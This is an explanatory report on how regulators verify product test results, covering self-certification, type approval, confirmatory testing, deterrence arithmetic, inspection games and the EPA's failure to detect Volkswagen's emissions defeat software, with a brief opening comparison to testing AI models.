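# Independent Confirmatory Testing and Manufacturer Self-Certification: Which Designs Reduce Gaming

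## What separates self-certification, delegated approval and independent testing?

A regulator that sets a rule for a product needs a way to check whether the product meets it. Standards bodies call this check conformity assessment. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes three parties to it: the firm that makes or sells the product, the buyer or user, and a "third party" with no interest in the sale. NIST notes that the third party does have a financial interest in the assessment itself.

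Regulators of cars and aircraft have tested products in different ways. In some fields they trust the manufacturer's own test results. In others, the manufacturer's employees act on the regulator's behalf, or the regulator tests the product itself or hires a laboratory to do so. Governments now face a similar choice over AI models, where a test score can bring costly obligations for the developer. The car and aircraft industries have decades of experience with how firms behave when a test result is worth money.

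### The basic arrangements

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and sells it without prior official approval. US vehicle safety works this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues no approval stickers or certificates. A carmaker decides which crash and brake tests to run, certifies that the car meets the federal standards, and ships it.

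Type approval requires an official decision before a vehicle goes on sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national approval authority certifies a type of vehicle, which can then be sold throughout the EU. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019) describes how the manufacturer submits a prototype and a technical service (a laboratory that the authority has designated) tests it, sometimes on the manufacturer's own premises. The manufacturer itself then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type, by issuing a certificate of conformity.

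US emissions control falls between the two. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate before sale, but the manufacturer runs the tests. The agency can then order a confirmatory test, which repeats a test whose result the manufacturer has submitted. The rules are in the *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The EPA can call in the car that the manufacturer tested and run the test again, and the new result replaces the manufacturer's. If the EPA declines to test, the manufacturer must repeat the test at its own facility if that version of the vehicle has failed before or if its emissions exceeded a set percentage of the limit. Both legally count as confirmatory tests, even though the manufacturer runs the repeat test itself in the second case.

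Delegated certification means that the manufacturer's employees carry out approval tasks on the regulator's behalf and under its supervision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this through Organization Designation Authorizations, or ODAs, of which Boeing is the best-known holder. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* gives the example of an aircraft manufacturer authorized to approve design changes in its own products. An "ODA unit" of two or more people inside the company does the delegated work. Under the statutory definition, which LegalFix reproduces, the company supervises the unit as the ODA holder. But the unit's administrator must hold a position with authority to act in the FAA's interest, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. The rule text in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Program* makes designees legally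 distinct from their employer while they perform a delegated function. Yet in a notice, the FAA (2021) set out to learn how often, in practice, one engineer both works on a design for the company and finds the same design compliant for the agency, which suggests that it did not know.

A third-party test is one run by an organization other than the manufacturer or the regulator, regardless of who pays for it. Private laboratories that crash cars under contract to NHTSA run third-party tests, as do many of the technical services that test prototypes for European approval.

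Market surveillance covers official checks on products already on sale or in use. For example, a national authority in the EU might run an emissions test on a van that dealers are selling. Each member state must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there. A related check, in-service conformity testing, measures whether vehicles in customers' hands still meet the emission limits. Manufacturers can do this testing without an outsider. The EPA (1999), for instance, required them to test samples of customers' cars at about one and four years old.

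The word "certified" does not show who assessed a product, because its usage varies. StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* reserves "certification" for statements by a third party and calls the manufacturer's own statement a supplier's declaration. Under US vehicle safety law, however, manufacturers certify their own cars.

### Seven choices behind the word "independent"

Testing can be independent in some respects and not in others. Somebody has to write the test, pick the unit, supply it, run the test, pay for it, see the result and decide what follows a failure, and a different party can do each of these.

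| Regime | Writes the test | Picks the unit | Supplies it | Runs the test | Pays | Sees the result | Decides after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety: self-certification | NHTSA sets the standard, manufacturer chooses its own tests | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| US vehicle safety: later check | NHTSA | NHTSA | Dealer, by ordinary sale | Contract laboratory | NHTSA | NHTSA, then manufacturer | NHTSA |
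| US emissions: original test | EPA | Manufacturer, within EPA rules | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, then EPA | EPA |
| US emissions: EPA confirmatory test | EPA | EPA, from the manufacturer's test cars | Manufacturer | EPA | EPA, at its own laboratory | EPA, then manufacturer | EPA, though the manufacturer may request a retest |
| US aviation: delegated certification | FAA sets the standard | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's staff | Manufacturer | ODA unit, under FAA oversight | ODA unit, under FAA oversight |
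| EU vehicles: type approval | EU legislators | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Technical service | Manufacturer, through fees | Technical service and approval authority | National approval authority |
| EU vehicles: European Commission check | EU legislators | Commission | Manufacturer, for compensation, or a car's owner | Commission, or a technical service that did not do the approval test | Commission | Commission, then the public | Commission and national authorities |

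A public body writes the standard in every row of the table, so the regimes differ in the other columns. European type approval has an outside tester, but the manufacturer chooses and prepares the car. NHTSA's later check depends least on the manufacturer, because the agency buys cars from dealers through competitive bids so that it tests cars a customer could have bought. The manufacturer still knows much about the test in advance, because NHTSA publishes step-by-step procedures. But the agency may change a procedure without notice, and it warns manufacturers that a car that passes the published procedure may not meet the full standard.

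People argue most about payment. Reform proposals in Automotive IQ's *European Car Testing* place the revenue that national authorities earn from approving cars "at the heart" of the system's lack of independence, and suggest replacing it with a levy of about €20 on each new car. This is a reformer's argument rather than a measurement. The international standards body ISO (2020) added "impartiality" and "independence" to its list of terms as separate entries, which allows for a distinction between the two.

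### Four kinds of gaming

Gaming here means raising a test result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. Some gaming is fraudulent and some is lawful, and gaming methods differ in what it takes to expose them.

The crudest method is to invent a figure or alter a measured one. Repeating the test with the same car and procedure can catch this, provided the repeat covers the quantity in question. A short laboratory test, for example, will not reveal an invented figure for how emission controls age over many years. The penalty can extend well beyond the one car. If the EPA finds that its results and the manufacturer's do not correlate, it accepts none of that manufacturer's data for certification until the manufacturer has explained the difference and shown its data to be valid.

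A golden sample is a unit that the manufacturer has specially prepared or chosen for testing and that does not represent what it sells. The test result is accurate for that unit but not for the cars on sale. Repeating the test on the same unit would give the same misleading result, so the remedy depends on who picks the unit. US emissions rules require parts that affect emissions to be randomly selected production parts or parts from the middle 50 percent of the tolerance range. The manufacturer also may not submit the development car it used to work out the engine settings under test. In addition, the EPA can demand production vehicles of its own choosing. Unlike that demand, the preparation rules depend on the manufacturer's honesty.

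Lawful optimisation for the test is harder to define. The manufacturer changes the product or the test set-up in ways that improve results much more under the official procedure than outside it. *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen* (Van Overstraeten, 2024) reports the European Court of Auditors' finding that carmakers exploited loopholes in the test requirements during the 2010s. Repeating the test does not help, because anyone who follows the procedure will get the same good result.

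Then there are products that behave differently when tested. The legal term in vehicle emissions is "defeat device", and the US definition takes some unpacking. It starts from any element of design that senses temperature, road speed, engine speed or another parameter in order to switch the emission controls on or off, delay them or adjust them. Such an element becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that one can reasonably expect in normal use. There are four exceptions:

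- the official test cycles substantially include those conditions, so that the test itself would register the effect;
- the vehicle needs the element as protection against damage or accident;
- the element does no more than starting the engine requires;
- an emergency vehicle needs it to keep its speed or power during a response.

A part can meet this definition without detecting a test. For example, a control that shuts down on cold mornings is a defeat device if the test laboratory is always warm, unless the manufacturer can justify it under one of the exceptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, uses a slightly different category, the "manipulation device", which makes a vehicle appear compliant under test when it does not comply on the road. The term also covers the manipulation of data on sensors, fuel consumption or battery durability.

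Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that 11 million of its diesel vehicles carried software that lowered emissions under standard test conditions. Repeating the standard laboratory test does not expose such software, even if the laboratory is independent. Only an off-cycle test, run under conditions that differ from the published procedure, has a good chance of exposing it.

Simply repeating the test works against one of the four kinds of gaming. If the regulator also takes its unit from a dealer's stock, it can catch golden samples. Catching the other two requires changing the test itself, and even then the regulator may find a gap that breaks no rule.

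### A true number and a useful test

Arguments about test results often confuse two questions. The first is whether the reported number is true, meaning that someone else would get the same figure with the same product and procedure. The second is whether the test predicts performance in use. A manufacturer can honestly report a result that gives a driver little idea of how a car will perform on the road.

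Confirmatory testing checks whether a reported figure is accurate, and regulators can define that check quite precisely. When a US carmaker repeats a fuel economy test at its own facility and the two results differ by three percent or more, it must test again or accept the lower figure. Similarly, under EU law, a vehicle does not comply if the authorities cannot reproduce the manufacturer's information. Neither rule addresses how well the figure predicts real-world performance.

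Official CO2 figures for European cars show how far test results can diverge from emissions on the road. The European Court of Auditors, drawing on work by the International Council on Clean Transportation (a research group), compares official averages for new cars with estimates of their road emissions. Between 2001 and 2016, the official average fell almost 31 percent, from 170 to 118 grams per kilometre, while the road estimate fell only 9 percent, from 182 to 165. The excess over the official figure grew from about 7 percent to about 40 percent. This can happen without anyone falsifying results. The figures alone don't establish the cause, since a test that was unrealistic from the start would leave a gap even if no manufacturer had tuned a car to it, though it is hard to see why such a gap would keep growing.

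A better test narrows the gap between official and real-world figures but doesn't eliminate it. The EU has since introduced a new laboratory procedure, the WLTP, partly for this reason. Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* describes data from on-board meters showing that petrol, diesel and plug-in hybrid cars all still fell well short of their official figures. The auditors had also warned that manufacturers might optimise for the new on-road test, leaving emissions high in driving conditions the test doesn't cover.

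Regulators can also fail to check whether the approval test predicts real-world emissions. *See, hear, speak no evil*, Transport & Environment's account of hearings in the European Parliament, reports that the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities made no checks outside the narrow approval test. Transport & Environment is a campaign group and not a neutral source. An authority that relied only on that test could have verified every number it received and still known little about the air in its cities.

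### Why results gather just below a threshold

Many rules impose no extra duty on a firm until it crosses a threshold, then impose the full duty. The US confirmatory test is a small example, because a result above a set percentage of the emission limit requires the manufacturer to test again, while a result slightly below that percentage does not.

Suppose a firm's natural result lies a distance *d* above the line, that crossing back would cost it *c(d)*, and that the duty would cost *D*. The firm gains by crossing whenever *c(d)* is less than *D*. For a firm very close to the line, *c(d)* is nearly zero, while *D* is as large as for anyone else, so the firms nearest the line have the strongest reason to move. Results should therefore cluster just on the cheaper side of the line and be sparse just beyond it. A charge that rose smoothly with each gram of emissions would give firms no such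 reason to stop at a particular point.

Crossing the line is gaming only if the product does not improve to match. Gaming is tempting when a product is close to the line, because a favourable test day or a slightly better unit can be about enough to move it across. Random variation can also let a manufacturer cross the line by repeating the test. A product with a 30 percent chance of landing below the line on any one run has an 83 percent chance of doing so at least once in five. Under the eCFR provisions, when a manufacturer tests the same car several times before submission, the last result is the official one. This prevents the manufacturer from picking the best result, but apparently not from stopping after a good one.

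Size thresholds work in the same way. Under Euro 7, a manufacturer with fewer than 10,000 new passenger cars registered in the EU each year can qualify to replace certain approval tests with its own declarations. US emissions rules lighten most certification duties for manufacturers with sales of 15,000 or fewer. A company could try to get under these thresholds by splitting in two. US regulators count firms together if one owns 10 percent or more of another, if a third party owns 10 percent or more of each, or if the same officers direct them. The EU also adds up connected manufacturers, except for those with their own factories and design centres. The drafters of both sets of rules presumably expected some firms to try to stay under the thresholds, but these safeguards don't show how many have tried.

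## When does the threat of a check deter cheating?

A firm that could profit from gaming a test must weigh that profit against the risk of getting caught. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treats all offences, including tax evasion, as this kind of choice. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere.

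Applied to product testing, the simplest version of this idea has four quantities. Let *a* be the chance that the regulator checks a product, *s* the chance that the check detects the cheat, *P* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. The firm pays the penalty only if the regulator both checks and detects, so its expected loss is *a* × *s* × *P*. A firm that cares only about the average outcome has no reason to cheat when

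*a* × *s* × *P* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a firm would gain $100 million from a cheat, the regulator checks 12 percent of products, and the test detects the cheat 90 percent of the time. (The 12 percent is illustrative, but the EPA also retests only some of the cars that manufacturers submit.) The chance of discovery is 0.12 × 0.9, or 10.8 percent, so the penalty must be at least $926 million to deter the cheat, more than nine times the gain. This penalty includes everything the firm loses on discovery, so if the regulator confiscates the $100 million gain, an additional fine of $826 million is enough.

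Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied the same condition to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger has nothing to gain from fare-dodging once the chance of inspection times the fine equals the fare, and the Munich figures roughly met that condition. At that point, fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. Those passengers' chance of being checked would have been lower than the official inspection rate.

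### When the test cannot detect the cheat

If *s* is zero, the expected loss is 0.12 × 0 × *P*, which is zero for any *P*, so no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. Checking every product doesn't help either. A regulator who only repeats the standard laboratory test has this problem with software like Volkswagen's. Even at a detection rate of 1 percent, the required penalty is about $83 billion.

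A test has a different *s* for each way of cheating. Since the firm chooses its method, a regulator who averages *s* over past cases will overestimate the deterrent. The relevant *s* is the one for the best-hidden method the firm can afford. Better detection of crude fraud may push determined firms towards subtler methods, although those usually cost more and need more people to keep quiet.

### How many units to test

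Some faults affect only some of the units a firm sells, for instance when a cheaper component goes into one car in twenty. If 5 percent of units fail, a regulator who tests three at random has a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of finding at least one failure. To have a 95 percent chance, the regulator must test 59.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can prove. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) calculates how many nuclear weapons the US must test to support claims about its stockpile. After *n* tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with the results is 1 − γ^(1/*n*), where γ is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Three clean tests therefore rule out only failure rates above 63 percent. Smaller populations need fewer tests, but the number falls more slowly than the population. Darby calculates that showing with 90 percent confidence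 that 95 percent of units work takes 45 tests for a very large population, 37 for a population of 100 and 18 for a population of 20.

None of this applies to a cheat built into the design. If every car carries the same cheating software, catching it depends on whether the test can detect it, and testing 59 cars is no better than testing one.

### False failures and safety margins

Measurements vary, so a test can fail a product that meets the limit or pass one that exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 100, a car's true emissions are 95, and measurements scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 5. The car will fail about 16 percent of tests. A careful manufacturer will design for 90, which cuts the risk to about 2 percent. This margin costs the manufacturer money but makes the car cleaner.

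The regulator too can add a margin, on either side of the limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, describes both options. Guarded acceptance passes only results that beat the limit by a set amount, and guarded rejection fails only results that miss it by a set amount. ISO/IEC (2012), summarizing the same guide, describes the choice as a balance between the consumer's risk of accepting bad items and the producer's risk of having good ones rejected.

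Guarded rejection protects honest firms but weakens deterrence, because a firm that games its result by a small amount can stay within the margin. If the regulator acts only on results above 110, a car that truly emits 105 will fail just 16 percent of the time. With *s* at 0.16 and the other numbers as before, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to deter cheating.

False failures also weaken deterrence by punishing those who comply, which reduces the benefit of being honest, as Avenhaus explains for arms control. If honest and dishonest firms face the same penalty for failing and the test wrongly fails honest firms with probability α, the condition becomes *a* × (*s* − α) × *P* ≥ *G*. In the example, a false-failure rate of 5 percent raises the required penalty from $926 million to $980 million. A test that failed honest and dishonest firms equally often would deter nobody. Regulators can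 reduce the problem by repeating a failed test before punishing anyone. If the errors are independent, the car at 95 would fail both tests only about 2.5 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the error comes from a badly calibrated instrument used in both tests.

### Random, targeted and announced checks

So far *a* has been a fixed number, but a regulator with a limited budget must decide where and when to spend it, and firms will respond. Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

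The timing of checks matters because firms can count visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and a firm that sees each visit. Suppose there is one inspection in four quarters, the firm wants to cheat once, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain. If the inspector publishes the date, the firm cheats in another quarter and keeps the whole gain. Under von Stengel's formula, the best schedule is to inspect with probability 1/5 in the first quarter and, if the visit is still unused, 1/4 in the second, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the last. The firm's expected payoff is then 60 percent of the gain. A penalty ten times the gain reduces this to about 21 percent, but no penalty reduces it to zero, because the inspector may come early, after which the firm can cheat safely. A regulator therefore shouldn't let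 firms learn that the year's checks are over. Deciding at random each quarter whether to inspect, regardless of earlier visits, would solve this but make the budget less predictable.

An inspector can announce the inspection policy while keeping the dates secret. Avenhaus and colleagues use the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it. In von Stengel's model, if the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the other party acts legally as long as inspections remain. Without that commitment, the other party sometimes cheats even while inspections remain. The firm should know the odds of a check and the penalty, but not the date. Advance notice of a visit is useful when the inspector needs particular staff or records, but it also gives the firm time to prepare a golden sample.

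Targeting raises *a* where cheating is most profitable. Avenhaus reports that inspection effort should be higher in groups where violations are more profitable, and that violations will also concentrate there. With the penalty fixed at $926 million, deterring a cheat worth $100 million takes a 12 percent inspection rate, while deterring one worth $20 million takes only 2.4 percent. But firms can evade a predictable targeting rule. If a regulator rechecks only results close to the limit, anyone inventing a figure will choose one further below it. The regulator therefore also needs to check some apparently safe products at random, which gives it an estimate of cheating that isn't skewed by its own suspicions.

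### Why heavy penalties may not deter

Under the inequality, a regulator could halve the inspection rate, double the fine and keep the same deterrent. This would save money, because checks use up resources while a fine only transfers money. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best with a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous punishment. For offenders who like risk, the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the punishment. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes, such as robbery and burglary, across US states, in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more. A cautious company board might well respond more to the size of the punishment.

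Large penalties also raise practical problems. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. If courts or ministers would impose the $926 million penalty in only half of proven cases, the penalty would have to double. A firm also can't pay more than it has. If the regulator could collect at most $500 million, the regulator would have to check about 22 percent of products instead of 12. Other firms are so large that punishing them in full would eliminate thousands of jobs or leave the government without a supplier. These firms may reasonably expect a settlement, in which case the figure in the statute overstates *P*.

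Delay also weakens penalties. A firm that discounts the future at 8 percent a year values a fine due in ten years at less than half its face value, so the $926 million would have to be about $2 billion to have the same effect.

A manager who cheats might gain a bonus this year or keep his job when a project is late, and shareholders will pay the fine after he has left. A penalty that deters the firm may not deter him unless he also risks dismissal, repayment of his bonus or prosecution. A large corporate fine gives firms a reason to police their managers, but firms too must detect the cheating.

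Reputation can make up for some of these weaknesses, because a manufacturer can lose sales without a court ruling. It works best when the fault harms the buyer. A driver whose brakes fail will buy the next car from another manufacturer, but one whose car emits too much nitrogen oxide may never notice, because other people breathe it.

### When the inspector sides with the firm

All of this assumes that an inspector who finds a cheat reports it. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, examines what happens otherwise. In his example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer samples them for faults and reports to an employer who can't judge quality. If the employer can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, he can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both do better when the engineer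 under-reports faults and they share the benefit. When the employer has no other evidence of quality, the engineer's reports become worthless.

The reward is rarely cash. Tirole's examples include defence contractors who hire the officials they have dealt with, and workers who repay a lenient foreman by not causing trouble. He describes part of his evidence as casual observation, so it shows that such favours exist but not how common they are. Long relationships make unspoken bargains easier to keep, so he favours rotating supervisors and using independent auditors, though he concedes that somebody must then monitor the auditors. His recommendation is relevant to later field experiments on auditors.

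Collusion also limits how much a heavier penalty can deter cheating. If inspectors suppress half of the violations they find, the required penalty in the example doubles to about $1.85 billion. But the more a firm stands to lose from an honest report, the more it will offer the inspector to prevent one. A second source of evidence, such as tests on cars already in use, makes hiding violations riskier for both the inspector and the firm.

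### The case for self-certification

If inspections before sale can miss cheating and firms can win over inspectors, it may be better to leave testing to the manufacturer and punish failures later. Self-certification lets a firm sell a product as soon as it is ready, without waiting for an official laboratory, and spares honest firms the cost of checks aimed at dishonest ones. The manufacturer also usually knows the product's weak points better than an outsider, so it can test the worst case instead of the published one. Liability after sale gives it a reason to do so, because it can't cite an official approval in its defense.

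Avenhaus makes this argument formally, though for nuclear and chemical facilities. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation. If the penalty exceeds everything an operator could gain by cheating until then, the operator will obey the rules without earlier inspections. Interim checks would only add false alarms.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how likely the fault is to be discovered after sale. If owners' complaints, accidents and official tests would expose it 60 percent of the time, a penalty of $167 million deters cheating that gains the manufacturer $100 million, even without a check before sale. If the chance is 1 percent, the penalty must be $10 billion. Self-certification therefore suits products whose faults become visible in use and can be traced to the manufacturer, provided that the firm will still exist and be able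 to pay when the faults appear. It works poorly for invisible vehicle pollution unless someone measures emissions on the road.

The harm done before discovery must also be tolerable. A recall can repair a faulty part, but it can't undo a fatal crash. The inequality leaves out this harm because it includes only the firm's gains and losses. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, there is a case for checking before sale even if the penalty would deter all deliberate cheating, because manufacturers can also make honest mistakes.

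## How does the US Environmental Protection Agency recheck carmakers' results, and why did it miss Volkswagen?

The EPA checks cars both before and after they go on sale, but it missed the cheating in Volkswagen's diesels for several model years, starting with 2009. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, is the fullest official account of the system and its failure.

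### From application to used car

A carmaker applies for approval of a "test group", a set of vehicles with similar engines and emission controls. One group can cover several models, and one model can fall into several groups. The EPA's *2008 Progress Report Vehicle and Engine Compliance Activities* (2010) describes a General Motors group that covers versions of the Chevrolet HHR and Cobalt. The agency issued 512 certificates for cars and light trucks for model year 2008.

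Before applying, the manufacturer tests low-mileage cars that represent what it plans to build. Each car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers connected to an electric motor that imitates the resistance of a road. A driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds while equipment collects the exhaust for analysis. The EPA has five standard patterns, or cycles, for exhaust tests:

| Standard cycle | What it imitates |
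|---|---|
| Federal Test Procedure | City driving, including engine starts, for 1,874 seconds |
| Highway Fuel Economy Test | Rural driving at an average of 48 mph and at most 60 mph |
| Aggressive driving test | High speeds and hard acceleration |
| Air conditioning test | A 95°F day with the air conditioning on |
| Cold temperature test | The city cycle at 20°F |

The limits apply for the car's useful life, which is 150,000 miles under the current standards, so a new car's result isn't enough. The manufacturer also ages a test car, or in some cases just the parts that control emissions, and measures how much the emissions rise. It adds that increase to the new car's result, so the certified figure is partly a forecast.

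In its application, the manufacturer must also disclose every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part of the design, including software, that senses driving conditions and adjusts the emission controls in response. These devices are common and often legitimate, but some are defeat devices. Officials can judge the listed devices but depend on the manufacturer to list them all.

EPA staff then decide whether to run a confirmatory test at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They pick some vehicles at random and others because of a risk, such as a new engine technology or an earlier failure. The EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, a filing to the White House budget office, puts the share retested at 10 to 15 percent. One passage describes this as a share of all the tests that manufacturers perform, and another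 as a share of all the vehicles they test for certification. The two can differ because one vehicle goes through several tests. Under either description, the vehicles rechecked are prototypes, so the figure is not a share of the cars on sale.

If the results satisfy the EPA, it issues a certificate, which lasts no more than a year. A manufacturer can ask for a conditional certificate, which lets it start selling before the EPA has finished testing. In return, it agrees to recall and repair the cars at its own expense if they exceed the limits.

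Manufacturers also do most of the checks after sale. They must borrow customers' cars and test them at more than 10,000 miles and again at more than 50,000. A high failure rate leads to a second round of tests and possibly a recall. Of the 1,183 older cars from model year 2003 that manufacturers tested on the city cycle, 4.1 percent failed. The EPA publishes such results in its *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data*. The agency also runs a smaller surveillance programme, for which it recruited two- and three-year-old cars from owners in southeast Michigan in 2008. Only one test group that year had failures that called for further investigation. It was a Volkswagen group that included the Golf and Jetta, but those cars were from model year 2005 and predated the diesels in the later scandal.

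### When a car fails the recheck

If a car fails a confirmatory test, the manufacturer may request a retest under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, so the failure doesn't immediately block a certificate. The EPA runs the retest, and that result becomes official. Before either test, the EPA may move certain adjustable settings on the car to any point in their range. This stops a manufacturer from relying on one favourable setting that owners or mechanics are likely to change.

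The agency's figures for model year 2008 show how often cars failed:

| Test | Failed confirmatory tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| City cycle | 41 | 14% |
| Aggressive driving | 6 | 5% |
| Fuel evaporation | 3 | 8% |
| Highway cycle | 0 | 0% |

These figures count failed tests, not cars, so a car that failed twice is counted twice. They also can't show how often manufacturers' results were wrong in general, because the EPA chose some of the cars expecting problems. The city-cycle failure rate fell from 18 percent the year before, but chance alone could explain the drop.

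The EPA reports that many cars passed on the second attempt. In other cases the test car had a problem that made it unlike the production cars, and the manufacturer fixed it and tried again. Only three failures in 2008 forced a manufacturer to change how it calibrated the vehicles it would sell. These were the Land Rover LR2, versions of the Dodge Ram pickup, and a sports car from the small manufacturer Koenigsegg. Every vehicle later built in those groups was cleaner as a result.

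The 50 failed tests led to only three changes. Some of the other failures were probably measurement noise, so a retest is fair. But a retest also gives cars that exceed the limit a second chance to pass. A car that exceeds the limit by enough to fail 84 percent of tests will pass at least one of two tests 29 percent of the time. The figures also leave out any manufacturer that built a cleaner car because it expected a recheck.

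The same report contains weak evidence of that effect for lawn and garden engines. The EPA ordered confirmatory tests on ten engine families. Fewer than half passed and more than a fifth failed. The manufacturers of the rest either never applied for a certificate or cancelled US production, so the EPA never tested those engines. These manufacturers may have withdrawn because they expected to fail, but they may also have had ordinary commercial reasons, and ten families are too few to tell.

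### What Volkswagen's software did

During a dynamometer test, a car's wheels turn while its steering wheel stays almost still, and its speed follows a published pattern to the second. According to the notice of violation that the EPA sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the software used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was being tested. It ran the emission controls fully when the readings matched a test and switched off key parts of them in other driving.

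The EPA alleged that cars with the 2.0-liter diesel engine emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in normal driving, and that a similar device in 3.0-liter cars raised emissions to nine times the limit.

A confirmatory test could not expose Volkswagen's software. When EPA technicians put a Volkswagen on their own rollers and ran the standard cycle, the software detected the cycle and turned the emissions controls on, just as it had in Volkswagen's laboratory. The two results agreed because both accurately measured a car in test mode, and that agreement would have reassured an official looking for invented numbers.

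The later checks had the same weakness, because the manufacturers' tests of customers' cars and the agency's routine laboratory work also used standard cycles. Software that could recognise the cycle could defeat all of these checks, even though they seemed independent because they involved different testers and cars of different ages.

### How outsiders found it

The discovery began with tests that the law did not require. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group behind the estimates of European road emissions, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. The resulting study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), covered three cars, which the researchers fitted with portable measuring equipment and drove on city streets, highways and hills in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted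 about 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat about 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit.

Three cars were enough because the cheat was built into the design. The BMW was a useful comparison because its readings should also have been high if road driving or the portable equipment raised them for any diesel.

Volkswagen at first blamed the high readings on technical faults, and the readings alone did not prove that it had installed a defeat device. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The power to withhold the next certificate produced an admission faster than a court case could have. By January 2017, the US Department of Justice had secured $4.3 billion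 in civil and criminal penalties and the indictment of six Volkswagen executives and employees.

Some US states measure exhaust from passing cars with roadside instruments, a method called remote sensing. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that Colorado's data contained anomalies in Volkswagen cars even before the West Virginia study, but people noticed them only when they went back to look. The EPA used such data irregularly because the quality was uncertain and sorting through so many readings took staff time. The auditors thought regular screening could find more violations and might be cheaper than extra laboratory tests. That seems right, although a pattern in a large, noisy dataset is much easier to see once someone knows which cars to look at. A roadside reading captures only a moment of driving, so it is better suited to choosing cars for a proper test than to proving that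 a manufacturer cheated.

### The EPA's three explanations

The EPA gave the auditors three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a very small part of the US car fleet and did not seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software. And the agency used only standard cycles for confirmatory testing, so it could not detect software built to recognise them.

Only the third reason explains the failure by itself. If the agency had given diesels more attention, it would have run more standard tests on them, and the cars would have passed. The complaint about disclosure is true, but a company committing fraud is very unlikely to list the device on a form.

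The agency also had plenty of warning that manufacturers might hide things. The auditors list these enforcement cases over defeat devices in cars and light trucks before 2015:

| Year | Manufacturer | Issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Chrysler, Toyota, General Motors | Removed outside-temperature sensors from new vehicles |
| 1974 | Volkswagen | Failed to disclose two devices that altered emission controls on about 25,000 cars |
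| 1995 | General Motors | Undisclosed fueling strategies that weakened controls on 470,000 Cadillacs and on various other cars |
| 1998 | Ford | Illegal devices that altered controls on 60,000 Econoline vans |
| 1998 | Honda | Disabled a monitor that shows when the engine needs servicing |
| 2003 | Toyota | Failed to disclose that a monitor on 2.2 million vehicles had limits in detecting fuel-vapor leaks |

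Not all of these were frauds. The EPA notes that a defeat device can result from poor design or from engineers misunderstanding how an engine and its controls interact. The Honda and Toyota cases involved diagnostic systems that warn of faults, rather than software that recognises a test. Still, three of the six entries, including Volkswagen's, involve a failure to disclose.

The EPA responded to defeat devices mostly with clearer rules and more published tests. It announced in 1972 that it would refuse to certify vehicles with defeat devices, and in 1978 it explained how to tell a legal device from an illegal one. After the 1998 cases, it required manufacturers to disclose and justify every device. It also increased the number of standard test cycles from one in 1972 to five, which made it harder for a car to pass if it was clean only in gentle city driving. But the EPA published each new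 cycle, so a programmer could write software to recognise it.

In late 2007 the EPA began using portable equipment on heavy trucks, partly to compare emissions on the road with those in the laboratory. So it already had equipment that could test a diesel car on the road when the first Volkswagens built to cheat emissions tests went on sale, though it would have needed money, staff and a reason to look.

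Outside experts told the auditors that there had been no clear red flag. They had also assumed that heavy US penalties and damage to a company's reputation would deter fraud. The assumption about penalties was reasonable, but penalties did little to deter a company that expected never to face them.

### Special testing after 2015

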